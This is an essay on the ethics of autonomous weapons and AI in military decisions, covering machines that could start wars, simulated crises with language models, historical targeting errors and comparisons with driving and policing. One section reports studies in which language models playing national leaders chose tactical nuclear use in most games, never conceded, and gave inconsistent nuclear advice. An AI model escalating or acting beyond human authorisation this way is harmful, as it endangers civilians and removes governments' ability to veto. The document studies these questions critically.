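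If a weapon attacks only the types of ship on its list, it will not attack a neutral country's frigate of an unlisted type. In that case, the judgement that people made beforehand has worked. But if the neutral country bought its frigates from the same shipyard as the enemy, the weapon may sink one and start a second war, between the neutral country and the side that used the weapon.

The frigate might also begin escorting the enemy's supply ships. Even if lawyers thought this made the frigate a lawful target, a captain would probably ask his government before attacking, because the attack could bring another state into the war. An unmanned submarine out of contact has no way to refer the decision to a government, and the people who wrote its instructions may never have considered this situation.

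Deciding in advance therefore works only while the political facts behind the orders stay the same. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day of a change that matters. An order that lasts six hours will then go out of date on about one mission in 400, but an order that lasts 30 days will do so on about one in four. (The 1% is invented, and in a tense week the real figure could be much higher.)

### Machines that start wars

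In all these cases, people have already chosen to fight. Phillips is concerned with systems that a state deploys in peacetime, without a particular objective, and allows to decide whom to fight and when. His example is a system that decides when to answer a surprise attack with nuclear weapons. Under just war theory, only a proper authority may begin a war, usually a state that represents its citizens and that other states recognise.

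Phillips tests the idea on the best case he can construct. One part of a system monitors armed groups around the world and, using more data than any human could read, detects a real and imminent threat that diplomacy cannot deal with. Another part attacks, respects the laws of war, and kills or captures the right people with the least possible loss. Nobody on its own side dies. The system may notify the government, but too late for anyone to intervene. Phillips asks, "Who went to war here?" He doubts that the state can have decided to fight, because the government knew nothing of the fight before it began.

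One answer is that the state decided when it switched the system on. International law already treats the conduct of a state's organs as the state's own. Phillips thinks defenders of autonomous weapons cannot give this answer, because they want machines to enforce the law impartially rather than carry out a nation's political will. That may be true of MacIntosh, whom he quotes, but other defenders need not agree with him. A government could order a system to protect its interests and accept responsibility in advance for whatever the system did.

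Phillips has a better argument about vetoes, which he takes from the philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji. Both the people in whose name a state fights and the people the war is supposed to benefit should be able to veto it. If Kuwaitis had objected to the American intervention of 1991, that would have been good evidence against it, since they could judge its value to them better than Americans could. But neither group can veto a war that is over before they hear about it. Authorising the system in advance does not solve this, because citizens can hardly judge a war without knowing who the enemy will be or what it will be about.

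Phillips also offers an argument in favor of letting machines start wars. Human authorities start unjust wars, and he finds it hard to imagine that a sufficiently competent machine, free of human influence, would have started the war in Iraq. Perhaps it should not matter who or what begins a war that meets every other condition of justice. He leaves open whether the principle of proper authority should change, but he is sure that a machine that started a war would violate the principle as it stands.

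A machine might also start a war without having been given that choice, because it acts so fast. Williams (2015), in *Democracy and regulating autonomous weapons*, says that regulators concentrate on the start of hostilities and the attack on a target because the just war tradition does. He expects machines to pass through both moments too quickly for people to stop them. Missile defences such as Phalanx and Patriot already react faster than people can, and slowing them would defeat their purpose.

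Shooting down a missile involves little politics, but an exchange of fire can involve a great deal. Suppose two states have armed drones patrolling either side of their border with orders to return fire. One state's drone strays across, and the other's automated missile launcher shoots it down. A second drone from the first state destroys the launcher and kills two technicians, and the other state hits the base that sent the drone. Each response might seem justified on its own, but within minutes 30 people are dead. A government might have let the first incident pass, but neither government had time to make that choice.

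Williams doubts that such weapons will have a decisive effect on how often states go to war, since wars have many causes. He wants democracies to consider much earlier which missions suit these weapons, and whether to accept some military disadvantage to keep their use accountable. This is sensible, but democracies would still be deciding in advance, and circumstances can change after they decide.

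### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how language models make political choices. Elbaum and Panter had one small model play eight nations in a 14-day crisis (*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). Payne had three larger models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Solopova, Skorik and colleagues gave six models the same briefings and choices as groups of university students in the United States (*LLMs as Strategic Actors*, 2026). Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked eight models to recommend a course of action in scenarios written by experts, about half of them on escalation (*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 2026).

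| Study | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Elbaum and Panter, 2025 | 1 model, 10 runs for each setting | Average escalation score of 6.37, or 2.76 with a prompt to consider de-escalation |
| Payne, February 2026 | 3 models, 21 games, 329 turns | Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of their games |
| Solopova and colleagues, March 2026 | 6 models, 4 crises | Models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time in round one, 16% to 33% in round two |
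| Jensen and colleagues, August 2026 | 8 models, 151 scenarios, about 380,000 answers | In escalation scenarios, 8% to 23% of answers chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use |

In Payne's games, no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. Twice, the game's random accidents raised GPT-5.2's choice to that level.

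Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from the rest of each scenario. Still, a time limit that makes a loitering drone safer might make a model planning a campaign more dangerous, if the model treats the limit as its last chance to win.

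The models that Solopova and colleagues tested justified their choices mostly in terms of cooperation, stability and reducing risk, although both the models and the students chose harsher actions in the second round. The models agreed with the students most about a wildfire and least about a confrontation in the Arctic. The students were not experienced statesmen, so disagreeing with them is not necessarily a mistake. These results differ from Payne's, which is a reason not to infer from one game that language models are generally warlike.

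Jensen and colleagues put different countries into otherwise identical situations. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. A system for recognising tanks would be faulty if its answer depended on which country was using it, but in strategy such a difference may be appropriate because countries have different doctrines. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

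The models' inconsistency is harder to defend. When the researchers asked the same question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the prompts, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The study has no human answers for comparison, and the experts who judged civilian deaths at an enemy headquarters also disagreed widely. But a government that consulted one of these models only once could not tell whether asking again would have produced different advice.

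Elbaum and Panter are more optimistic. Making their model's output less random cut its average escalation score by 48%, and asking it to consider de-escalation cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. They conclude that it is too early to call for restrictions on language models in national security. They tested only one model, which they chose because they expected it to be hard to restrain. Their result also means that adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt can greatly change how aggressive a simulated country is. Writing such a prompt for a real government would be making policy, even if a technician did it.

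Most of these results concern choices that political leaders and senior commanders make, such as whether to threaten an enemy or make a concession. No model in the four studies had to decide whether to fire at a particular vehicle. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so for now models are more likely to influence those decisions as advisers. The results are therefore better evidence for Roff's worry about machines that make strategy than for the claim that every shot needs a political judgement.

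Drinkall's study came closer to examining single attacks, since its models chose strikes from a menu as a crisis developed. In the simulation, average civilian casualties per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A weapon with a fixed limit on civilian harm would not have become more permissive as the crisis went on. The models' choices cast doubt on critics' usual assumption that a decision to kill improves when it takes the wider conflict into account. Considering the wider conflict led McChrystal to forbid lawful strikes in Afghanistan, but Drinkall's models accepted more civilian deaths as their conflict continued.

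## Do soldiers already decide mechanically?

Soldiers do not always consider the wider conflict, or even the person they are aiming at. Armies drill recruits to fire on cue and expect them to obey orders, and many soldiers now see their targets only as symbols on a screen. A defender of delegation can argue that handing the decision to machines would change little, because armies have already made it mechanical.

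### Drill and refusal

Some of the evidence about drill comes from its defenders. The US Army historian S.L.A. Marshall claimed that fewer than a quarter of American riflemen in combat during the Second World War fired their weapons, mainly because they were afraid of killing. Kilner (2002), in *Military Leaders' Obligation to Justify Killing in War to their Soldiers*, acknowledges that later researchers have criticised Marshall's methods and disputed his figure. But the army believed him, so it had junior leaders give explicit orders to fire and built ranges where man-shaped targets pop up without warning and fall when hit. Kilner reports that firing rates then rose to 55% in Korea and 90% in Vietnam, though these figures also deserve some caution.

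The training seems to have worked as the argument from simplicity would predict. An American private who fought in Mogadishu in 1993 recalled that the Somalis running across an intersection "were just targets out there". Vietnam veterans in a 1973 study ranked being told to fire above being fired upon as a reason for shooting. Kilner, a US Army officer, accepts that such training lets soldiers kill "without making the conscious decision to do so".

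He does not think this makes the training wrong. He thinks a soldier's reflex should match what they would choose after reflection, and that leaders owe their soldiers an explanation of why that choice is right. Soldiers can therefore act quickly and still exercise judgement. Suppose recruits train on a range where some pop-up figures hold rifles and others hold children. After enough practice, the recruits fire or hold fire in under a second and may not remember deciding anything. Their reactions still reflect a judgement about whom a soldier may shoot, which their instructors made beforehand and the recruits have learned to share.

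A defender of autonomous weapons can reply that engineers build earlier judgements into a machine in much the same way. This is a fair comparison with the soldier's reflex, but a soldier can also override the reflex. In March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Some men in the same company refused to shoot, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and had them flown to safety. My Lai is evidence that soldiers can obey even orders to kill civilians, but also that some will refuse or intervene, and an army would lose that restraint if nobody present could refuse.

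Soldiers do not always have such clear reasons for holding fire. Kilner quotes an officer whose engineers came under fire during a half-hour battle in the 1991 Gulf War. Only the tank crews shot back. The officer could see the enemy, but he could not say whether his men had trusted the tanks to win or had been unwilling to kill. An army can't rely on this kind of hesitation to protect civilians, since soldiers may hesitate just as easily when the target is lawful.

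In "reconnaissance by fire", soldiers shoot at a place where enemies may be hiding, without knowing whom they might hit, to see whether anyone shoots back. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, report that the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller uses this practice to argue that a gap between a soldier's general aim and the particular people killed is nothing new. They reply that the soldier still understands what a human target is and what it means to kill one, and can take responsibility for doing so. This is a real difference, but the soldier's understanding protects a family hiding there only if it leads him to look more carefully or hold fire.

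### Must a machine be perfect, or only better than soldiers?

Arkin bases his case for autonomous weapons on how badly soldiers sometimes behave. He takes his figures from the US Army Surgeon General's 2006 survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
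| Agreed that they would report a comrade for unnecessarily damaging private property | 43% | 30% |

Seventeen percent also agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and well over a third would have allowed torture in some circumstances. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report this.

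Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal human beings to keep to the laws of war under the horror of combat, even with training. He does not expect robots to be perfect either, only to do better than soldiers. Howard's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* calls this Arkin's main point, more important than the particular software he designed.

The survey is good evidence that anger and group loyalty endanger civilians. It is weaker evidence about targeting, because it records attitudes and admitted mistreatment. Arkin's list of findings doesn't include how often troops shot the wrong person, so an engineer could not use it to show that a machine is better than the average soldier at telling combatants from civilians.

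Sparrow thinks Arkin has set the wrong standard. He suggests that the standard for avoiding deliberate or negligent attacks on civilians is perfection, because an innocent life is at stake. Someone who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers typically kill three. People may reasonably expect full compliance from soldiers, even though soldiers seldom achieve it.

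If an army had to meet this standard before it could fight, the standard would also rule out human armies. A general who sends 10,000 soldiers into a city knows from earlier wars that some of them will probably kill people they should have spared. Sparrow could answer that each soldier is able to obey the law, so a soldier who commits murder is at fault himself, whereas someone who launches a machine with a known error rate has accepted its errors in advance. This is a good answer about murder, but it is less convincing about honest mistakes, which soldiers also make at a fairly predictable rate and cannot always avoid by trying harder. The law requires only feasible care to avoid such mistakes.

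The soldier in Sparrow's example has a poor excuse because he could have killed no civilians at all. A commander may not have that option. Suppose an army has to clear a street and cannot wait, withdraw or find a safer method. If its soldiers would probably kill three civilians by mistake and its machines would probably kill two, the difference matters a great deal. Sparrow says that Arkin's argument depends on a consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results alone. But the duty of precautions requires attackers to compare methods by the harm they would do, and one can accept that duty without being a consequentialist. Sparrow's standard seems right for anyone who could avoid the errors, but it does not settle which method to use when every available method involves some.

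Some defenders add that civilians might prefer the machine. Sparrow discusses a claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army because the army was much more destructive. He replies that such consent is close to coerced, since the attacker is in effect threatening people with something worse if they refuse. That seems right about consent, but their preference could still be good evidence about which method did less damage.

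### Measuring the comparison

Heller (2023) goes further than Arkin in describing why soldiers fall short. Drawing on decades of psychological research, he says that bias, negative emotion and bodily limits profoundly distort human decisions, especially in combat. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if it proves that the weapon can comply with the laws of war at least as well as human soldiers would. He thinks machines may meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities.

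Heller also argues that the laws of war have a "machine logic". They sort people and objects into paired categories, such as combatant and civilian or fighting and surrendering, mostly by visible behaviour. He says the rules take this form so that soldiers can follow them. This is a good explanation of why much of the law is simple, since a frightened nineteen-year-old cannot investigate somebody's intentions. But the rules on precautions and proportionality do not rely on pairs of visible categories.

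The test needs error rates for both humans and machines. Heller quotes another lawyer, Marta Bo, who objects that it is hard to compare AI and human targeting errors without statistics on the human ones. He answers that psychologists have studied how people make mistakes under stress, and that extensive statistics exist on how accurately soldiers shoot. Neither kind of evidence directly measures how often a patrol mistakes a farmer for a fighter.

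The evidence about machines can be just as weak. Schwarz and Renic trace two figures in Heller's 2023 article to companies selling the technology. One company claimed 94.78% accuracy in recognising objects. The other claimed nearly 95% certainty in detecting weapons, in a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Heller now agrees that states must not rely on such claims. He still expects machines to improve faster than soldiers, partly because an army can train machines on many more situations and cannot expose recruits to a realistic fear of death. This is plausible, but it does not show that any particular weapon passes his test.

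### The Vincennes, the Patriots and the Kabul strike

Three well-known mistakes show how procedures already shape decisions to kill. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport the military also used. The cruiser shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) describes how the crew came to believe they were facing an F-14 fighter.

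The ship picked up a military identification signal, probably from a fighter on the ground, and an operator matched it to the airliner that had just taken off. An officer had a sailor check the timetable for the flight, but the room was dark, the flight was 27 minutes late and the two airports were in different time zones, so the sailor didn't find it. The computer had reassigned the contact's track number to an American jet landing on a carrier far away, and when the captain asked about the contact by its old number, the crew told him that it was descending at 450 knots. The airliner was climbing at about 360 knots, and the ship's own radar showed the climb and the correct civilian signal.

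The official explanation was less complete. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that the ship's Aegis combat system had collected accurate data and that investigators could not satisfactorily explain the reports that the aircraft was descending. He also doubted that the errors had changed the outcome. Without the false identification, he said, the crew would still have labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain had less than five minutes to decide. So the procedure treated the aircraft as an enemy until proven otherwise. Wood proposes the opposite default for autonomous weapons, which would treat every unidentified person as a civilian.

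Arkin uses this case to argue for machines. He attributes the mistake partly to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe, and he says robots need not do this. A program that simply read the radar would have detected that the airliner was climbing. But a program given the wrong track number, or told to treat unknown aircraft as hostile, might also have fired.

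Another officer, David Carlson, correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner. He commanded the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, and when he heard that the contact was an F-14, he tested the claim by aiming his missile radar at the aircraft. A fighter would probably have reacted, but this aircraft did not. He also saw that it was climbing steadily and detected none of a fighter's radar emissions. According to Cox, Carlson did not pass on his conclusion because he assumed that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture than his own. Aegis was the better system, but the *Vincennes* crew was misreading it.

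During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the software itself misidentified aircraft. In March, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing its two crew. Based on the jet's flight path, the system had classified it as a missile homing in on radar. It had also received no friendly identification signal, probably because the jet's transponder had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and accepted the classification. A British board of inquiry later found that the criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad for the threat from Iraq. In April, Patriots shot down an American Hornet, killing the pilot, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile.

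Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that campaign, and the Patriots shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. Despite the low rate, this was a poor record, because the Patriots engaged only about nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The procedure took account of speed, direction and a missing signal, but gave too little weight to how much of what was in the sky was friendly, which was almost everything.

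Time pressure mattered less in Kabul. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, analysts followed a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours because they had intelligence that Islamic State would use such a car in an attack. They saw the driver stop at a building they linked to the group and load containers they took for explosives. A drone then fired a missile at the car and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers probably held water. The US Air Force's inspector general found no violation of law, but blamed confirmation bias and communication failures. He also said the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch.

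Howard argues that drone operators often get to know the people they watch far better than an artillery officer or a bomber crew would. In Kabul, eight hours of watching gave the analysts more details but did not lead them to question their explanation for them. Arkin could fairly count this as another case of scenario fulfilment. However, a recogniser set to detect a white Corolla, a suspect building and men loading containers would have detected all three.

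### Approving a machine's suggestions

The crews in these cases interpreted a contact or a car. In newer systems, software may suggest the target, leaving a person only to approve it. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on a system called Lavender, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, and that the army knew from a sample check that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

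The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. The army and the officers disagree most about how well analysts reviewed the targets. If the officers' figures are right, ten people could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 21 hours each, and applying the sample's error rate to the whole list would give some 3,700 mistaken identifications.

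Schwarz and Renic quote a description of work linked to Project Maven, an American system that sifts data to suggest targets, in which a person could authorise "as many as 80 targets in an hour", or one every 45 seconds. In February 2025, an Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that software had once mistranslated an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip of a grenade launcher. The person checking the translation missed the error, which could have put people who were discussing payments on a target list. The officer caught it only because he happened to be there.

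Experiments also suggest that people easily defer to a machine. In 1999, the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended an action that the other instruments showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

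Colin Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Merced, and his colleagues published experiments in 2024 on decisions to kill. Volunteers briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one from memory and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then gave its opinion, which was random. When it disagreed, volunteers usually changed their minds, doing so about two thirds of the time in one experiment. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, but accuracy fell to about 50% after they heard the advice. The volunteers were not trained soldiers, and the researchers designed the task to make them unsure. But officers reviewing suggested targets are often unsure too, and may have been told that the system is good.

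Deferring to a machine is not always a mistake. Heller points out that people also ignore sound advice from machines, which is called "undertrust". If the system is more accurate than its reviewer, the reviewer will make the results worse by overruling it often.

Overruling the machine makes a target list more accurate only if the reviewer rejects wrong targets at a higher rate than right ones. In an invented example, a system suggests 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. An officer who approves 95% of them without looking closely will pass 950 targets, of which about 95 are wrong, so the error rate is still a tenth. A more careful officer might catch 60 of the wrong targets but also mistakenly reject 45 lawful ones. That would leave 895 targets, of which 40, or about 4.5%, are wrong.

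### Remove the reviewer or restore the review?

Some people conclude that human review is already nominal, so little would be lost by removing it. Heller makes a conditional version of this argument, saying that "we want humans in the loop if we cannot trust autonomous weapons", and out of it if we can. His position is consistent, and it answers those who treat a human signature as a safeguard whatever the signer does. But evidence that reviewers approve almost everything doesn't show whether the machine's suggestions are good. If Lavender's error rate was about 10%, removing a reviewer who caught none of the errors would save 20 seconds per target and leave all the errors in place.

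Schwarz and Renic draw the opposite lesson, that approval has become a mechanised task because designers and armies have put speed and volume first. The officers spent 20 seconds on each name because of the number of names and the demand for targets, not because that is how long it takes to decide whether to kill someone. An army that wanted real review could have used fewer suggestions or more reviewers, and accepted that it would attack fewer people.

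That seems the better lesson from the target-suggestion systems, where the shortage of time was largely the army's own choice. It applies less well to missile defence, because the speed of an incoming missile limits how long a Patriot crew has to decide. There the army has to do most of the careful work beforehand, for example by setting narrower criteria and keeping aircraft away from the batteries.

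Restoring review also takes more than time, as the eight hours in Kabul showed. Carlson reached the right answer because he had his own radar, looked for evidence against the label he had been given and was willing to disagree with it. The captain of the *Vincennes* needed somebody to tell him the label was wrong. After the shooting, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended that a senior officer on such a ship confirm important reports, especially ones that change the picture just as the captain is about to fire. An officer who sees only the machine's suggestion and a button marked "accept" cannot confirm the report, however conscientious he is.

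## Is the decision simpler than driving, policing or medical diagnosis?

Defenders of the argument from simplicity compare decisions to kill in war with other moral decisions, but seldom say which ones. Driving, police shootings and medical diagnosis are fair comparisons because a mistake in any of them can kill somebody. Companies have already automated driving in several cities.

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay have proposed a way to tell which decisions suit machines. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that AI makes people more important in war. Machine learning has made prediction easier, which raises the value of good data and clear judgement, and both are often missing in war.

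Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as working out that a shape on a road is a tank. Judgement means deciding how much each outcome is worth. Their National Interest article for a general audience, *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, gives the example of a program that predicts rain. Somebody still has to decide whether getting wet would be worse than carrying an umbrella.

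A machine can make the whole decision if it has plentiful, reliable data and somebody can settle the judgement in advance. Some medical diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, so a developer could program the treatment in advance. But for diabetes or depression, the right treatment varies so much between patients that a doctor has to decide each time. Goldfarb and Lindsay combine the two conditions into four cases, each with a military example.

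| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Machines have the advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation is risky (targeting error) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence and planning) | People have the advantage (strategy and command) |

The laws of war and a commander's orders might put many attacks in the top row, because they specify in advance what a weapon should destroy. Defenders of the argument usually call this part of the decision simple. But an attack with a clear goal can still belong in the top right, where Goldfarb and Lindsay consider automation risky. For example, a program with precise instructions for destroying tanks will apply them to anything it misidentifies as a tank.

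In a later article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay examines whether war meets eight conditions that two other researchers proposed for automating a task with machine learning. The conditions include large sets of examples, clear feedback, a task that changes slowly and some tolerance for error. He finds all eight complicated in war, though he thinks tolerance for error is the easiest to meet because commanders accept that some bombs will miss.

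Lindsay is assessing war as a whole, and some tasks within it are much better suited to automation. A weapon that looks for warships has a fairly small set of shapes to learn, and drones now film so much of the front in Ukraine that pictures of military vehicles are no longer scarce. Lindsay accepts that automation works where armed forces have made a problem stable and well defined. His doubts apply most strongly to attacks in which the enemy can change the problem or nobody can check the result.

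### An opponent, poor feedback and permanent harm

In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American project to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. As Lindsay recounts, Parnas objected that the software would have to tell warheads from decoys, though no one would know the characteristics of either before the battle. Engineers could not test the software under realistic conditions or repair it during a war that might last only 30 to 90 minutes. The navy, by contrast, used to fly programmers to its ships by helicopter to fix the ships' software.

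Systems that learn from examples are less brittle than the rule-based programs Parnas was writing about, but they still learn from examples collected before the enemy adapted. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever adversary will change the problem or tamper with the data. In 2023 Russia laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers, apparently to confuse missiles that compare a target with a stored image.

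Few people on the road try to make a self-driving car misidentify them. In war, if an army's software recognises most tanks, enemy crews have a reason to disguise theirs as lorries. An error rate measured in spring may therefore be wrong by autumn, even if the software hasn't changed. If the army retrains the software to catch disguised tanks, it will probably flag more real lorries as well.

Poor feedback makes such a change hard to notice. A driver who hits a cyclist usually knows at once, but an attacker may see only smoke and rubble on ground the enemy controls. The US military at first defended its 2021 drone strike in Kabul. It acknowledged the mistake 19 days later, after journalists had investigated, but most strikes happen in places with far fewer reporters.

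Armies can also measure the wrong thing. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* lists the Vietnam "body count", which American commanders used to measure progress, among the historical failures of mathematical approaches to war. Commanders cannot tell from a body count how many of the dead were fighters and how many were civilians unless somebody finds out who each person was.

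Suppose 100 of an army's 1,000 strikes hit the wrong people, and investigators discover ten of these mistakes. The army's records will show an error rate of 1% when the true rate is 10%. If engineers train a program on those records, they will teach it that the other 90 mistakes were successes.

Mistakes in driving and medicine can also kill, as when a car crashes or a doctor misses a cancer. But a doctor can often start a treatment, watch how the patient responds and adjust it, and a car that misidentifies an object at a hundred metres may correct the error at fifty. A weapon can check its target again before it fires, but it cannot undo the shot. Death is also the intended result of many attacks, so the system that carried out a mistaken attack may be unable to distinguish it from a correct one.

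### Five tasks compared

These differences do not always count against weapons, as a comparison of particular tasks shows.

| Task | What somebody has to find out | Opponent | How mistakes come to light | Can the decision wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | What is on the road and where it will go next | Rarely | Quickly, through damage and crash reports | Often, by slowing down, but the car must keep choosing a speed and direction |
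| Police use of lethal force | Whether this person is about to kill or gravely injure someone, and whether anything less would stop them | Sometimes | Usually, through witnesses, cameras and an inquiry | Sometimes, by taking cover or talking |
| Medical diagnosis | Which condition explains the patient's symptoms and tests | Rarely | Often, through further tests or the patient's progress | Often, by ordering another test |
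| Missile interception | Whether an object is a hostile missile heading for something worth protecting | Yes, with decoys and new flight paths | Quickly if a missile gets through, more slowly if the target was a friendly aircraft | Hardly ever |
| A patrol in a town | Who is fighting, who has stopped, and whom a shot might hit | Yes, hiding among civilians | Poorly, especially after the patrol has left | Sometimes, by withdrawing or watching |

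Missile interception is the military task in the table that best fits the claim of simplicity. A weapon that guards a ship can do most of its work using only an incoming missile's speed, height and direction, and the missile has nobody on board whose status matters. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, notes that purely defensive systems of this kind cause less concern than other autonomous weapons. The decision is arguably simpler than driving through a city, where a car has to predict what dozens of people will do. But it can still go badly wrong, as it did with the Patriot batteries in 2003, and holding fire is not a safe default when a real missile is coming.

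The patrol is harder than driving in nearly every column of the table. It faces everything that makes a street difficult for a car, including crowds, parked vehicles and children who run out without warning, and some of the people there are trying to deceive it. Its one advantage is that it can often hold fire, while a car at speed cannot safely do nothing.

Diagnosis is harder to rank because it involves two tasks. MacIntosh says it is relatively easy to program a system to diagnose an illness from a description of the symptoms, and relatively hard to teach a machine to see that a patient is in pain. A decision to kill can be divided similarly. If somebody tells the machine that the people in a building are enemy soldiers and that no civilians are near, little remains to decide. But the patrol has to establish those facts itself, and the people it observes may be hiding them, whereas most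 patients want their doctor to get the answer right.

### Where war asks less than policing

The comparison with policing is the argument's best support. Under principles that a United Nations congress adopted in 1990, police may intentionally kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. National laws vary, but they generally require an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The US Supreme Court held in 1985 that police may shoot a fleeing suspect to stop him escaping only if they have probable cause to believe that he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to them or others.

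Suppose a man is asleep in a parked car with a rifle beside him. A police officer may not shoot him, even if she is certain he has killed before, because he is not threatening anyone and she could probably arrest him. If he is an enemy soldier in a war, the other side may lawfully attack him in his sleep. The soldier who finds him needs to know which army he belongs to and whether he is wounded or has surrendered. She does not need to know what he was about to do, and she generally does not have to try to capture him first.

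Status-based targeting therefore removes the questions police find hardest, which concern a person's intentions and the alternatives to lethal force. A uniform settles many of the remaining questions. The law requires fewer findings about the sleeping soldier than about the sleeping suspect, though whether belonging to an army is a good enough reason to kill someone is a separate moral question.

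Deciding to kill in war requires more thought about bystanders than a police shooting does. A police officer could seldom justify shooting a gunman if she expected to kill two bystanders as well. A soldier may be allowed to cause such deaths, so somebody has to decide how many are acceptable.

The decision is also closer in difficulty to policing when fighters wear no uniform, because soldiers then have to judge what a person is doing, much as police officers do. At a checkpoint, the driver of a car that fails to stop may be a bomber or a father who did not see the signal. The soldiers have no uniform to identify the driver as a fighter and only a few seconds to interpret the driver's behaviour.

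MacIntosh says that deploying a robot is ethically not much different from deploying a soldier into battle or a police officer on patrol, because in each case we appoint an agent that we do not then directly control. This may be right about appointing agents, but soldiers and police officers face different problems. A robot that could lawfully fight a uniformed army would not necessarily be fit to replace a police officer, and in an occupied town it might have to do both jobs on the same street.

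### What measured reliability requires

Driving is the best example of a life-and-death task that companies have automated in public, with measured results. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 95% fewer, or about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Crashes causing any injury were 82% less frequent.

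These are the company's own figures, but outsiders can check them against public crash reports, and other evidence also shows lower rates. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, cites an analysis by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found a 68% lower rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for the overall driving population.

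Such a comparison needs a full count of crashes, and US regulators require operators of driverless cars to report even minor ones. It also needs the number of miles driven, which only a few operators publish, according to Jang. Finally, it needs a human crash rate for the same conditions. Waymo takes this from police records, adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figures because people do not report about a third of injury crashes.

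The amount of driving matters too. If human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, a fleet could easily cover a million miles without one by luck. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet with no serious crashes is better than human drivers, one needs roughly

miles required ≈ 3 ÷ human crash rate,

which comes to about 14 million miles. If the fleet does have a crash, it needs more.

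Even with all this, the data can mislead. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers, so there were fewer people to hurt. This accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often human and driverless crashes caused injury. The operators' written accounts also favoured the operators. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but a language model identified only seven of these from the accounts.

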